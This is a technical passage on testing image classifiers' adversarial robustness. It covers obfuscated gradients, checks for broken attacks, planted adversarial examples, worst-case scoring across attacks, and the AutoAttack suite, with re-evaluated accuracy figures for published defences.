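| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
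| Image transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered, some also random | ℓ2 0.005 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | Shattered | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | ℓ2 0.005 | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | ℓ∞ 0.031 | 47% |
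| Cascade adversarial training | None found | ℓ∞ 0.015 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues concluded that seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and that their attacks defeated six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially. The count of seven is slightly high because it includes the detector, which its designers had told them was not meant as a defence. The detector missed high-confidence adversarial examples made against the undefended classifier, so defeating it required no repair of the gradient. Cascade training shows that a model can have useful gradients and still be weak.

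### Testing for the symptoms

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. A badly configured attack can also produce most of them, so a tester who sees one should check the attack's settings before attributing the result to the defence.

**One-step attacks beat iterative attacks.** If PGD breaks fewer images than FGSM with the same budget, it is probably stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss. Its steps may also be too short. For example, ten steps of half a brightness level can't use more than five levels of an eight-level budget. If PGD breaks more images, that doesn't rule out masked gradients. Na and colleagues' one-step network would pass this test easily because it collapsed under the iterated attack.

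**Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** Someone with full access can do everything that an outsider can, so a white-box attack that does worse is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. The original tests of thermometer encoding showed this symptom. Adversarial examples made on another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. A poor choice of step size or loss can also make a white-box attack do worse than a black-box one. A defence with random outputs can also make mistakes by chance, and an attacker who queries it thousands of times will find some of them.

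The test is uninformative if the black-box attack is weak. *Fluently Lying* (2026) argues that an object detector built from spiking neurons doesn't mask its gradients, because attacks transferred from other models had no effect while white-box attacks had a large one. But transfer can also fail because the models are too different, and the paper leaves attacks that query the detector itself to future work.

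**Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success.** If the budget covers the full brightness range, the attacker can replace any picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. The steps need to grow with the budget, because 20 steps of two levels can move a pixel value by at most 40 levels.

**Random search can find adversarial examples that PGD misses.** For images that PGD failed to break, testers can classify 100,000 or more random points within the budget around each one. If some of these points fool the model, PGD should have found them. A randomised defence may misclassify a point by chance, so testers need to classify each successful point several times. Searching around 1,000 images takes at least 100 million classifications. If the search finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that no adversarial examples exist, because the effects of random pixel changes mostly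 cancel out.

**A larger budget doesn't lower accuracy.** Repeating the attack at several budgets and plotting accuracy can reveal this problem. A flat stretch or a rise suggests that the attack can't take advantage of the larger budget. The cause may be a fixed step length, chance variation in a randomised defence or label leakage.

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, ran such a radius sweep on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. They used 100 steps of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and varied the budget from 0 to 64/255. Accuracy fell gradually as the budget grew. They also varied the number of steps from 5 to 1,000 at a fixed budget of 8/255, and accuracy levelled off after 50. These are good signs, but the sweep stopped short of 128/255, where an attack can turn any image into the flat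 grey picture and true accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%.

A smooth curve also doesn't mean that the attack is as strong as it could be. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left one of the models at 62.65% accuracy, and a targeted version with a different loss lowered that to 60.07%. Square Attack, a black-box attack, didn't lower it further, which Rebuffi and colleagues took as more evidence against masking. For their largest network, however, they report 67.63% after each of the three white-box attacks and 64.64% after Square Attack, which would be a sign of masking. A copying error is more likely, since the targeted attack lowered accuracy by two to three and a half points on every other network tested with the same budget.

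### A missing setting in CLIPure

In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) reported 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a defence that adjusts CLIP's representation of an image before classifying it. An appendix now explains that the white-box results were wrong. The defence adjusts the representation by following a gradient of its own, so an attacker has to differentiate through that gradient. The software does this only if the create_graph option is on, and the researchers had left it off, so the attacker received an incomplete gradient.

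Two of the five symptoms could have exposed the mistake. On a dataset of car pictures, one version of the defence had scored higher at 4/255 than at 2/255, and Zhang and colleagues had attributed this to randomness. They also write that they had run only white-box attacks, although the paper names AutoAttack, whose standard set includes Square Attack. When they ran Square Attack at 8/255, the accuracy of the simpler version, CLIPure-Cos, fell to 3.32% on CIFAR-10. Its adjustment had been swinging the representation back and forth and leaving it close to where it began, which explains why the defence had barely reduced clean accuracy.

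The other version, CLIPure-Diff, shows that a black-box test alone can be misleading. It averaged about 59% under Square Attack across 13 datasets, but BPDA reduced it to 0.1%. The appendix's summary still calls this version "exceedingly robust", and one of its tables still lists 94.6% under BPDA, so someone who read only the appendix would miss the correction.

A tester can also check for this kind of bug by fixing any randomness, moving the image a very small distance along the computed gradient, and comparing the change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. If the two don't match over a range of small distances, the gradient is probably wrong.

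### Models that pass and still mask

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes defences that "generally pass" the tests but lose much of their accuracy under a new attack. Two of these defences, Feature Scattering and AvMixup, use heavy label smoothing, which trains the model to spread its probability over several classes instead of putting nearly all of it on the correct one.

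To isolate the effect, Naseer and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with one FGSM step after a large random change to each image. Without smoothing, 20-step PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. When they lowered the target probability for the correct class from 100% to 25% and shared the rest among the other nine classes, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. Training with ten attack steps instead of one removed most of the effect. They argue that smoothing weakens the gradients near the training images, but this explanation is less convincing than the experiment because PGD uses only the signs of the gradients.

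Their attack uses directions from a second model whose gradients are known to be useful, and rescales the logits of the model under attack. This somewhat weakens the objection to the symptom list, because an attacker could find the faults by using more than the defended model's own gradient, which is also the idea behind the black-box test. But a tester who ran a weak black-box attack, saw it do worse than PGD and stopped there would have missed them.

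Masking can also appear and disappear during training. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. In some runs, TRADES produced models with overestimated robustness and a jagged loss around the images. When this happened, accuracy under ten-step PGD fluctuated only slightly, but FOSC and SGCS, two measures of how the attack's gradients behaved, changed sharply within the same epoch. Rebuffi and colleagues plotted the loss around two test images and found smooth surfaces, though they admitted that such plots are hard to interpret further.

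Recent papers still treat passing the list of tests as proof that a defence doesn't mask its gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that its defence kept a steady lead over the baseline as attacks grew stronger, and counts this as evidence against masking. A defence that masked its gradients equally well at every attack strength could produce the same result. *MPD-SGR* (2025) also goes through the five tests and concludes that its spiking networks don't obfuscate their gradients, which is especially hard to establish for such networks.

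### Spiking networks

A spiking neuron adds up its input and fires when the total passes a threshold. Its output jumps from 0 to 1, so the true derivative is useless, as it is for thermometer encoding. Engineers train these networks by replacing the jump's derivative with a smooth surrogate on the backward pass, as BPDA does. Testers have often reused the training surrogate for the attack, though it may not be the best one for attacking.

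*Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogate gradients and found that the choice greatly affected the attack's success, although earlier work had found that it mattered little for training. In *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023), an earlier defence kept 45.01% accuracy and the new one 53.61% under FGSM with the surrogate used in training. Changing the surrogate's shape or parameters made the attack stronger. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) therefore runs ten-step PGD separately with each of several surrogates until one succeeds.

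This check matters for claims that spiking networks are naturally robust. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended networks did about as well as several leading defences, and attributed this to gradients with many zero entries. It ruled out masking because the size of the gradients stayed stable. A stable size rules out vanishing and exploding gradients, but a gradient of normal size can still point in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

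The way a spiking network learns can also obfuscate its gradients. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) found that in networks whose layers learn from their own local signals, gradients computed from those signals guided attacks poorly. The paper treats this obfuscation as different from the three established types. It proposes taking the gradients from a surrogate model during the test and leaving training unchanged.

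### Diffusion-based purification

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise in many small steps. DiffPure, a defence from 2022, adds noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and classifies the result. This process is long and random, and storing the values needed to differentiate through it takes a lot of memory. DiffPure's designers therefore approximated the gradient with the adjoint method. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this choice because the method's accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

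Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient instead. They saved the image and the noise at each step, then worked backwards and recomputed one step at a time, which takes longer but needs far less memory. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they combined this with EOT and compared the results with those of earlier attacks on the same type of defence.

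| Attack | Accuracy left |
| --- | --- |
| Adjoint approximation, as published for DiffPure | 70.64% |
| DiffAttack (2023), as published | 46.88% |
| DiffAttack, rescored over 50 purifications | 61.57% |
| Exact gradient, scored over 50 purifications | 42.75% |

The first published figure was about 28 points too high. An earlier re-evaluation with full gradients, cited in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), had already put the robustness of diffusion purification at around 46.84%. The approximation is still in use, however. *NADD* (2026), which proposes another purification defence, acknowledges that adjoint gradients are inexact but uses them wherever it can't compute full ones. Attempts to compute the full gradient can also go wrong. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review, Kassis and colleagues found that diffusion purification pipelines yielded incorrect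 gradients.

Standard tools such as AutoAttack are not a reliable test of diffusion-based purification defences. *DiffAttack* (2023) says AutoAttack fails against them because of unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness. AutoAttack has a version for random defences, but *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) points to cases where that version was weaker than the standard one.

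Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. When rescored, DiffAttack did almost 15 points worse than its published result. Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful the first time a random run gives a wrong answer, since the same image might be classified correctly on the next run. *Keep It Real* (2025) had the same problem. PGD left an estimated worst-case robustness of 14.1% on 64 images, but the defence also misclassified some images by chance. Du and colleagues therefore save the attacked images and classify them afterwards with fresh random draws, averaging over enough purifications that the answer stops changing. In tests of their own attack, using 50 purifications instead of one raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% and lowered robust accuracy from 45.69% to 42.75%.

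## Check that the attack itself works

An attack can fail even when the gradients are sound. Its steps may be too short to use the whole perturbation budget, its code may discard the adversarial examples it finds, or it may target the wrong label. A low success rate can therefore mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is broken.

The easiest check is to run the attack, with the same code and settings, on a model without the defence. In *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), 100 steps of PGD reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and an adversarially trained network's to 48%. If an attack can't break the ordinary network, the fault is in the attack. But an attack that passes this check may still fail because of something in the defence, so the tester also needs evidence from the defended model. Pintor and colleagues look for it in the record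 of the attack run. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022), Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues plant an adversarial example in a modified copy of the model and check whether the attack finds one.

### Six warning signs in the attack run

| Indicator | What the tester measures | Failure it reveals | Suggested fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Unavailable gradients | Whether the gradient is exactly zero or the software can't compute it | An operation has no useful derivative, or numbers have rounded to zero | Use BPDA, or compute the loss from the logits |
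| 2. Unstable predictions | How much the loss varies at 100 random points very close to the image | The defence is random or its loss is jagged | Average over many draws, as in EOT |
| 3. Silent success | Whether the attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a failed image | The code returns the last point | Return the best point |
| 4. Incomplete optimisation | How much of the attack's progress came in the last ten steps | The attack stopped too early | Take more or longer steps |
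| 5. Transfer failure | Whether the altered image fools the stand-in model used to compute it but not the real defence | The attack ignores part of the defence | Use a stand-in and a loss that cover every part |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | Whether the attack fails even without a budget | The attack gets stuck where no adversarial example is near | Change the loss |

Indicators 2 and 4 need a threshold. For indicator 2, Pintor and colleagues compute

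> V = min( average over j of |(L₀ − Lⱼ) / L₀| , 1 )

L₀ is the loss at the image and Lⱼ is the loss at the j-th nearby point. The points lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the image, about a quarter of one brightness level. The indicator gives a warning if V is at least 0.1. V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 for the two defences with noisy losses and at most about 0.03 for the other seven models, so the exact threshold makes little difference for these models.

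For indicator 4, let Bᵢ be the best loss that the attack has reached by step i, out of n steps:

> D = |Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀| / (largest B − smallest B)

The indicator gives a warning when D is at least 0.01, meaning that the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the progress. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D is 1 whenever the attack makes any progress, and the indicator gives a warning even if the attack has already converged.

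Pintor and colleagues found the silent success fault in the PGD code of four popular libraries: CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. AutoAttack had a related problem. When it failed, it returned the original image, which is misleading if the tester then tries the returned images on another model.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking indicators 1 and 2 on ten images before the full attack, because a fault there would make the rest of the run useless. After the run, the tester checks indicators 3, 4 and 5, fixes any problems found and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails for no known reason, the tester runs the unconstrained attack on ten images. For indicators 1, 2 and 6, a positive result on one image is enough for a warning.

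### How far the scores fell after the repairs

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences on 100 images each, then repaired the attacks. They chose defences whose published tests were known to be flawed, except for deep neural rejection, which four of the team had helped to design and nobody else had broken.

| Defence | Indicators triggered by the original test | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack |
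| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only each layer's largest outputs) | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity (several dissimilar networks) | 4, 6 | 48% | 0% |
| "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" (a detector) | 4, 6 | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a gradient-distorting layer | 5 | 74% | 1% |
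| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | 4, 6 | 75% | 3% |

Some of the faults were trivial. The attack on ensemble diversity took ten steps of 0.003 under a budget of 0.031, so without a random start it couldn't reach the edge of the budget. Raising the number of steps to 100 was enough to fix it. The original tests of both detectors used a version of PGD that followed the raw gradient instead of its sign, and the gradient was so small that the attack barely changed the image.

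With k-Winners-Take-All, PGD found adversarial examples for 23 of the 100 images but then moved on to points that the model classified correctly. Keeping those adversarial examples would alone have lowered accuracy from 67% to 44%. The repaired attack still triggered indicators 4 and 6 on some images, so a better attack might lower accuracy below 9%.

A random defence may have misclassified, just by chance, the best point that the repaired code saves, so the tester should classify the saved images again, as Du and colleagues do.

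The paper gives the MNIST budget for defensive distillation as 0.5 in the main text but 0.3 in the appendix. At 0.5, the flat grey picture is within the budget, so any model's accuracy would have to fall to about 10%. The original attack was broken in either case, but the accuracy under the repaired attack is evidence about the defence only if the budget was 0.3.

The ordinary evaluations of the undefended network and the adversarially trained network triggered no indicators. This is some evidence that the indicators don't raise false alarms, but two models are a very small sample.

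Pintor and colleagues also used two versions of Auto-PGD to test six recent robust models, five of them from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. All six models triggered indicator 6, and the unconstrained attack failed on between two and ten of the ten images.

Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong. An unconstrained attack may get stuck far from the original image, in a region that an attack limited to changes of eight brightness levels never enters. The warning is a good reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show that the published accuracy is wrong or by how much.

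### What the indicators miss

Pintor and colleagues warn that a run without warnings doesn't prove robustness, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs. Their indicators would probably miss two cases from the previous section. Indicator 1 requires the whole gradient to be zero, so it would miss the CIFAR-10 model in which rounding had erased almost every entry. GAIRAT's score barely changed between 20 and 200 steps of PGD, so indicator 4 would have had little to detect.

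The indicators also don't measure how robust a model is. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded 20-step PGD runs on 3,000 images for each of several small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar loss curves and gradient directions that were similarly stable from step to step. The number of steps before the first wrong answer did distinguish the networks, but that number is nearly a measure of robust accuracy itself. A smooth run is therefore a sign that the attack is working normally, but it isn't extra evidence that the defence works.

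Common tools now include some of these checks. According to Pintor and colleagues, AutoAttack now warns about randomness and zero gradients, and RobustBench flags a model if Square Attack lowers its accuracy further than the gradient attacks do. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) used the indicators to check its PGD results. It also ran AutoAttack, which is sensible because the indicators apply only to gradient attacks and detect only known faults.

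### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack on a problem with a known answer. For each image, they replace the last layer of the defended network with a new one that has only two classes. They train the new layer to put the clean image in one class and a chosen altered version, within the budget, in the other. The altered version is therefore an adversarial example, and if the attack finds none, robustness can't be the reason.

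The earlier layers stay the same, so anything in them that interfered with the original attack should still interfere with it. Very large or small logits can also weaken an attack (see the previous section), so Zimmermann and colleagues scale the new layer to keep its logits in the original range.

The planted image must be hard to find by luck but easy to find with a good gradient. As a simplified example, suppose that the earlier layers pass the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image through unchanged, and that the planted image moves every value up or down by exactly ε, in a random pattern. The new layer adds up all changes to the image, counting each as positive if it goes in the same direction as in the planted image and negative otherwise. The planted image then scores 3,072 · ε. Another random pattern of the same size scores only about 55 · ε above or below zero, because its changes mostly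 cancel out. If the layer's decision boundary is just below 3,072 · ε, random search has practically no chance of finding the planted image. But the sign of the gradient is the planted pattern, so FGSM finds the image in one step.

Real networks combine the pixel values nonlinearly, so the attack needs more steps. For a defence without a detector, a full run with the paper's settings goes as follows.

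1. Choose 512 random images from the CIFAR-10 test set and do steps 2 to 7 for each. The budget is 8/255.
2. Make 999 mildly altered copies by changing each pixel value by a random amount, and keep them at least 5% of the budget away from the limit. Add the clean image.
3. Make the planted image by moving every pixel value up or down by the full budget, choosing each direction at random.
4. Run these 1,001 images through the defended network and save the output of its last layer but one.
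5. Train a two-class final layer on the saved outputs until it separates the planted image from the other 1,000 without error. If this is impossible, skip the image.
6. Scale the new layer's weights to match the original range of logits. Then move its decision boundary almost up to the planted image. The paper's setting for this is κ = 0.999, and larger values of κ make the test harder.
7. Attack the new classifier from the clean image, using the original attack with its original settings. Separately, try 400 random changes, half from inside the budget and half at its corners, where every pixel value moves by the full amount.
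8. Over all images, calculate how often the attack succeeded and how often random search did. The attack passes if it succeeded on at least 95% of the images and random search did much worse.

Two defences needed different numbers, with 9,999 mild copies for one and ten planted images for the other. Testing all thirteen defences in the study took about 2,500 GPU-hours, or 13 days on Zimmermann and colleagues' eight-GPU machine.

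The comparison with random search matters because the tester can change the test's difficulty. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, but that advice alone could let a poor attack pass. They also consider an attack weak if it does no better than random search, though they don't say how much better it should do. A published pass rate therefore means little without the success rate of random search and the difficulty settings.

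### Results on thirteen defences

Zimmermann and colleagues report in their abstract that the original evaluations of 11 of 13 defences failed the test, while stronger attacks that broke these defences passed. The detailed results confirm the 11 failures but show that the stronger attacks passed for only 7 of those 11 defences. For the other 4, the stronger attack scored higher than the original but still below 95%.

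Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to attacks that were good enough to break the defence but not the best possible. Their results for one of the four, a 2019 defence by Mustafa and colleagues, support this. PGD left it with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD with 8.16% and FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, with 0.71%. When Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD found the planted weakness less often, while FAB still found it every time.

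The test also revealed a flaw in the evaluation of a defence that nobody had yet broken. Sarkar and colleagues (2021) had reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but their attack found an adversarial example in only 4% of the modified classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues traced the low score to a mistake in the code. Batch normalisation layers rescale a network's internal values using averages that should stay fixed during a test, but these averages kept changing while the attack ran. When Zimmermann and colleagues corrected the mistake and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, the test score rose to 100% and the defence's accuracy fell to 1% or less.

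All thirteen defences were weaker than claimed, so these results measure how often the test catches a bad evaluation, but not how often it would reject a good one.

Two bad evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one, the attack worked, but the testers had given it the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. On an image that the model already misclassified, the attack pushed the model away from its wrong answer and sometimes to the right one. The test can't detect this because the modified classifier gets every clean image right, so the predicted and correct labels are always the same. The testers could remove the error by counting an image as defended only if the model also classified it correctly before the attack.

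The other was Feature Scattering, one of the defences that Naseer and colleagues said generally pass the tests for masked gradients. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of its modified classifiers even with 9,999 mild copies, so the test was too easy to show anything about the attack.

### Defences that include a detector

A detector rejects suspicious-looking inputs, so the attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore choose a planted image that the detector accepts. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the modified problem, in which case an attack that ignores it can still pass. Zimmermann and colleagues add an inverted test, in which the detector rejects the planted image and the attack has to find an image that is rejected. An attack that ignores the detector should do badly in at least one of the two tests.

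They used both tests on ML-LOO, a detector from 2020 whose designers had attacked only the classifier. That attack scored 26% in the regular test and 63% in the inverted one. An attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

### What a pass leaves open

A pass shows that the attack can solve the modified problem. The attack may still miss many of the original model's adversarial examples, because these may be harder to find than the planted ones. A failure is more informative, as long as the tester hasn't made the modified problem harder than the real one.

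The standard version also needs a linear last layer. Zimmermann and colleagues adapted it to a group of such layers and to a classifier that compares an image with a stored pattern for each class. They say adapting it to classifiers built on generative models may be difficult or impossible. They advise designers of unusual defences to develop their own tests on the same principle.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, applied the planted-example test to a new defence that combines predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy versions of the image. The original evaluation, which used AutoAttack, passed the test in only 60% of cases. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. An attack built for the defence lowered these figures to about 11% and 14%, measured on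 100 images from each dataset. The test had correctly indicated that the original figures were too high, but it did not provide an estimate of the true ones.

Zhang and colleagues also made a mistake in an earlier version of their attack. It ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's result instead of the original image, so the altered images went up to ten times over the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the error. An attack that exceeds the budget can easily pass the planted-example test, so success rates need checking too. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk, and a separate program loads them with the original images and evaluates them against the original defence.

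## Run several different attacks and score each input by the worst

An attack can work as intended and still miss adversarial examples. PGD follows the gradient of one loss from one starting point, and on some images it stops at a point that the model still classifies correctly. Running it again the same way often gives the same result. A second attack is more useful if it fails for different reasons.

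Restarting an attack from a new random point can lead it to a different peak of the loss. Replacing cross-entropy with another loss can restore a gradient lost to rounding. An untargeted attack mostly pushes the input towards whichever wrong class is closest at the start. If it gets stuck, attacks aimed at each wrong class in turn can still succeed. An attack that uses only the model's outputs doesn't need gradients, though it usually needs many more queries.

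### The per-input worst case

After several attacks, an input counts as defended only if all of them failed on it:

> robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ minₐ c(i, a)

Here n is the number of test inputs, and c(i, a) is 1 if the model classifies input i correctly after attack a and 0 otherwise. The list of attacks should include one that leaves the input unchanged, so that inputs the model already misclassifies don't count as defended.

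Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly. Attack A succeeds on images 1, 2, 3 and 4, attack B on 3, 4 and 5, and attack C on 5 and 6. Robust accuracy is 60% against A alone, 70% against B alone and 80% against C alone. Together the attacks succeed on six images, so robust accuracy against all three is 40%.

The average of the three scores, 70%, doesn't reflect what a sensible attacker could do, since someone who can run one of these attacks can run all three. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark. The lowest single score is also too high here. The combined figure can't be worked out from the single scores. It would be 60% if every image that fell to B or C had also fallen to A, and 10% if no image had fallen to more than one attack. The tester therefore has to record the result for each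 image.

To save time, testers often run the attacks as a cascade, in which each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones. In the order A, B, C, the running score is 60%, 50% and 40%. In the order C, B, A, it is 80%, 60% and 40%. The final score is the same, but B appears to break one image in the first order and two in the second, although it can break three on its own. The falling scores in a paper may therefore be a poor measure of how strong the later attacks are. To check whether a black-box attack beats a white-box one, which is a symptom of masked gradients, the tester should run both on the same full set of images.

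### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that testers could get a worst-case score without tuning anything. It runs two versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), then FAB, then Square Attack.

**APGD with cross-entropy.** Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size throughout. APGD starts with steps of 2ε, as wide as the whole range permitted for a pixel value, and halves them when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

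- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last check, and the best loss hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack continues from the best point found so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels and can shrink to an eighth of a level by iteration 93. Each move combines three quarters of the new gradient step with a quarter of the previous move, which smooths the path.

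Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy loss, APGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε worked best.

**APGD with a targeted loss.** The second version replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

> DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

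The maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is negative while the model is right and becomes positive when a wrong class overtakes the correct one. For the logits 10, 0 and −5, it is −10/15, or about −0.67. Multiplying them by 11 gives −110/165, which is the same number. For every image, any positive factor cancels, and so does any constant added to all the logits, so neither changes the gradient with respect to the image.

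AutoAttack uses a targeted form, which pushes the image towards a chosen class t:

> targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The new denominator keeps the loss from becoming constant. If the correct class ranked first and the target third, the old denominator would equal z_y − z_t, so the loss would be −1 however the logits changed, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. AutoAttack runs 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.

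Targeting made a large difference for some models. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form of the attack reduced accuracy further than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons. In one of these, accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted form and 35.93% under the targeted form. On MNIST, the untargeted form was usually slightly stronger.

**FAB.** The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and the tester then compares its size with the budget. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, treat the model as linear near the current point, so that the boundary between the correct class y and another class l is flat. Its distance is approximately

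> d = |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖

For an ℓ∞ budget, the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The attack finds the point on this flat boundary closest to the current image and the one closest to the original image, then moves to a mixture of the two. Including the second point keeps the search from drifting away from the original. Whenever the model gives a wrong answer, the attack moves a tenth of the way back to the original and searches again from there, which tends to produce smaller and smaller changes.

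FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the logits by a constant leaves d unchanged. One run also gives the accuracy at every budget, because it records a distance for each image. AutoAttack uses a version with nine target classes, because the original computes a gradient for every class at every step, which takes too much computation for ImageNet's thousand classes.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search and no gradients. In each round, it changes a randomly placed square of pixels, using roughly the full perturbation budget. It keeps the change only if this reduces the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The attack succeeds once the margin is negative. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule (*Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*,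 2022). AutoAttack allows it 5,000 queries per image.

### The re-test of published defences

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without randomness, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, they measured 0.03 points more than the published figure, which its designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack.

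The table shows six of these models: two adversarially trained networks by Mądry and colleagues, Feature Scattering, k-Winners-Take-All, one model by Pang and colleagues, and one by Chan and colleagues. The first four numeric columns each show accuracy under a single attack.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
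| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |
| Feature Scattering | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% | 60.6% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

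Three of the four attacks failed badly on at least one of these models. FAB found no adversarial examples for k-Winners-Take-All, so the model's accuracy under that attack was the same as its clean accuracy, 79.28%. The targeted APGD was the most reliable, and was less than 12 points worse than the best of the four attacks on every model.

Combining the attacks usually lowered the score only a little below the best single attack's score. The gap was at most about two points among the models in Croce and Hein's main results, compared with 20 points in the invented example. So the main reason to run four attacks is that the tester doesn't know in advance which one will work.

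Croce and Hein had chosen the targeted versions after trying both kinds on many of the same models, so the suite may have looked slightly better than it would on new ones. But Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues later reported lower figures than the original papers for almost all the defences on their much longer list.

The suite also lowered the published figure in all nine tests of randomised defences, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. For these tests, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step, as in EOT. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack.

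### Several attacks and several threat models

The four attacks all use the same norm and budget, so running more of them gives a tighter upper bound on the model's true robustness within that budget. If other kinds of change are also allowed, the true robustness may itself be lower. Even a perfect ℓ∞ test can't reveal a weakness to changes outside the ℓ∞ budget.

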